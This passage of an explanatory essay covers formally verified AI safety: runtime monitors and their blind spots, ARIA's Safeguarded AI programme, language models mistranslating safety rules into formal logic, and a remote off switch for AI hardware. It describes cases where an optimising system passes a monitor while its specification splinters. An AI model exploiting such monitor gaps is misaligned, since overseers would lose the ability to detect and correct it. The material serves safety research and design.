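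Some of the criticism is out of date. Dickson expected that advances in AI would not help much with such models until it was too late, but AI has already helped enormously with the proofs themselves, as the Lean proofs of 2026 show. This lowers ε and the effort verification takes, though it helps much less with simulating a human body.

### Can monitoring detect splintering?

Finally, the defenders reply that a system can check its world model while it runs. If observations contradict the model, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the machine to a safe state. A backup is essential for a system like a self-driving car, which can't safely switch off on a motorway. It helps less with a system that gives advice, because nobody can take back advice once someone has acted on it.

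This kind of monitoring catches wrong predictions. At the zoo, it would notice the worn damper, because pushes would come closer together than the model allowed. Whether it also detects splintering depends on what the model contains, as the workshop of red cubes and blue eggs shows:

| Situation | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|
| A blue cube arrives, and the model includes only colour | Nothing, because the cube is one more blue thing |
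| A blue cube arrives, and the model includes shape and expects every cube to be red | A failed prediction |
| The machine makes 1,000 blue cubes, as its model predicted it would | Nothing |

The second row is encouraging, because a monitor that relies on features occurring together will often raise an alarm when they no longer do. The third row is the dangerous case, because the machine's world model is accurate and every observation matches it, so the monitor raises no alarm even though "count red" and "count cubes" now differ by a thousand. AIXI-atomic would also pass such a monitor.

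A monitor would have to compare specifications with each other to detect splintering directly. The framework permits this because it accepts a set of safety specifications instead of just one, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidates differ. A monitor could run "count red" and "count cubes" side by side and alert a person when their results differ. This works only if somebody has included both in the set. If the machine must instead satisfy every candidate at once, it may be unable to do anything useful. For example, a set that includes the broadest reading of "harm" would forbid opening a bakery near another one.

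*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) takes monitoring further by proposing that an agent continually measure how well its model matches its surroundings and treat its guarantees as weaker where the match is poor. The paper argues that this is needed because verification during learning usually relies on strong assumptions, such as a known model of the environment, which "collapse" in open-ended settings. For example, a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse might find a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts no danger there only because the robot has never seen the forklifts, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

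In another of Delgrange's examples, a blocked corridor invalidates part of the specification. A language model then rewrites the specification and generates a new world model to match, and the verifier checks one against the other. This is probably fine for a corridor, because the owner still wants the parcel delivered without collisions. But the check shows only that the new specification and world model agree. If the instruction had been to avoid harm, and the new situation had given "harm" more than one possible meaning, the language model would have chosen one and the verifier would have had nothing to check that choice against.

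### How Britain's programme changed course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

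In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had dropped a plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the necessary abilities would appear without ARIA's money. The programme would instead build a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. He suggested, as a possible demonstration, a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

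ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the agency also cancelled a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and moved the focus to cybersecurity. According to the page, the original plan relied on the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and events proved this false.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from the cancelled strand to the toolkit, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The lower chance of agreement matters for Hatfield-Dodds's point about tools and agents, because a gatekeeper can stop an AI only where the equipment's owners have installed one.

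None of these reasons is that specifications turned out to be too hard, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. But it moved the programme's first applications to an area where his objections have less force. A firewall's rules are about packets, addresses and keys, which engineers have defined and built. ARIA's 2026 funding call had one track for building verified components and another for adversarial evaluation. Adversarial evaluation is sensible after cases like WPA2, where the attack exploited something the proof didn't cover.

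When proofs become easy to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and examine these specifications and assumptions. The runtime monitoring she describes compares observations with the model, so it would mainly catch wrong predictions. Her auditing tools come closer to a test for splintering, because they would search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another part of the programme addresses whose preferences a specification should reflect, and how to combine them when people disagree about acceptable risks. For scientific models, in which causes are often uncertain, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness.

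### From plain language to formal rules

People usually state safety rules in ordinary language, so a person or a program has to translate them into formal rules. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of AI agents, and found that language models' translations are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning.

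A translator might turn the rule "an agent must log in before it reads any data" into a formula that means "if the agent reads data, it logs in at some point". The formula is syntactically correct, and a verifier can easily check plans against it. The verifier would accept plans in which the agent logs in before reading data, but also plans in which it logs in afterwards. Even a formula that required the right order might let the agent log in as one customer and read another's records.

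The clearest figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced valid notation 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues warn that verifying a plan against a wrong translation gives false assurance. They also give seven of the survey's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating.

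These percentages describe old models, and newer ones probably do much better. Errors in meaning are likely to persist, however, because software can't check meaning as easily as notation. Human reviewers don't reliably catch these errors either, as the formal theorem statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* showed. Planetarium could count them because it includes a correct translation of each problem, but no such translation exists for "don't harm anyone".

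Tan notes that under partial translation, a reviewer who checks only what the formal rules leave out will miss anything that belongs to neither part. Suppose a verifier confirms that a medical report contains every required field, and a doctor is asked only whether the report is clear. Then nobody checks whether the numbers belong to the right patient.

### Which properties suit a proof

A property suits a proof when people agree on what its terms stand for and have built the things in question to match. The examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give vary widely in this respect:

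| Property | What its terms stand for | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program translated from C into the language Rust does what the original did | Two programs | Whether the original did what people wanted |
| Nobody can log in without the right credentials | Messages and keys | Who has the credentials |
| A DNA synthesiser never makes certain pathogens | Strings of four letters | Whether the list of sequences is complete |
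| A self-driving car avoids collisions in stated conditions | Positions and speeds | Whether the sensors work and other drivers behave as assumed |
| A household robot never harms anyone | Disputed | What counts as harm |
| A chatbot never lies | What the system believes and what listeners understand | How to measure either |

The first three are well suited to proof. Their terms refer to software and interfaces, which engineers can specify exactly, and researchers can separately investigate what the proof leaves open. For the synthesiser, biologists can argue about which sequences belong on the list without affecting the proof that the machine obeys it.

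The car is an intermediate case, and more hopeful than Dickson's argument might suggest. Nobody can formally define what counts as correctly identifying a pedestrian in every possible camera image. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one can still define safety for the whole car, for instance as keeping a certain distance from every object. Distance is easy to measure, and a monitor can detect when a prediction about another driver fails.

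Honesty is hard to define formally. Three possible rules give the same result for most ordinary lies, but not for a genuine photograph shown without context, which Dickson mentions as a way to mislead people. The first rule forbids false statements, so it allows the photograph. The second forbids creating false beliefs, so applying it requires a model of the listener. The third forbids statements that the system believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is hard for a black box.

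Welfare is harder still, because people disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants or something else, and a capable AI could create situations in which these no longer coincide. Some safeguards for such cases are suited to proof. Dalrymple and colleagues include AI hardware with a remote off switch in their list of early targets. Engineers could prove that the chip's design stops all computation within a second of receiving a valid signal, regardless of what the software is doing or how welfare is defined. People would still have to notice that something was wrong and send the signal.
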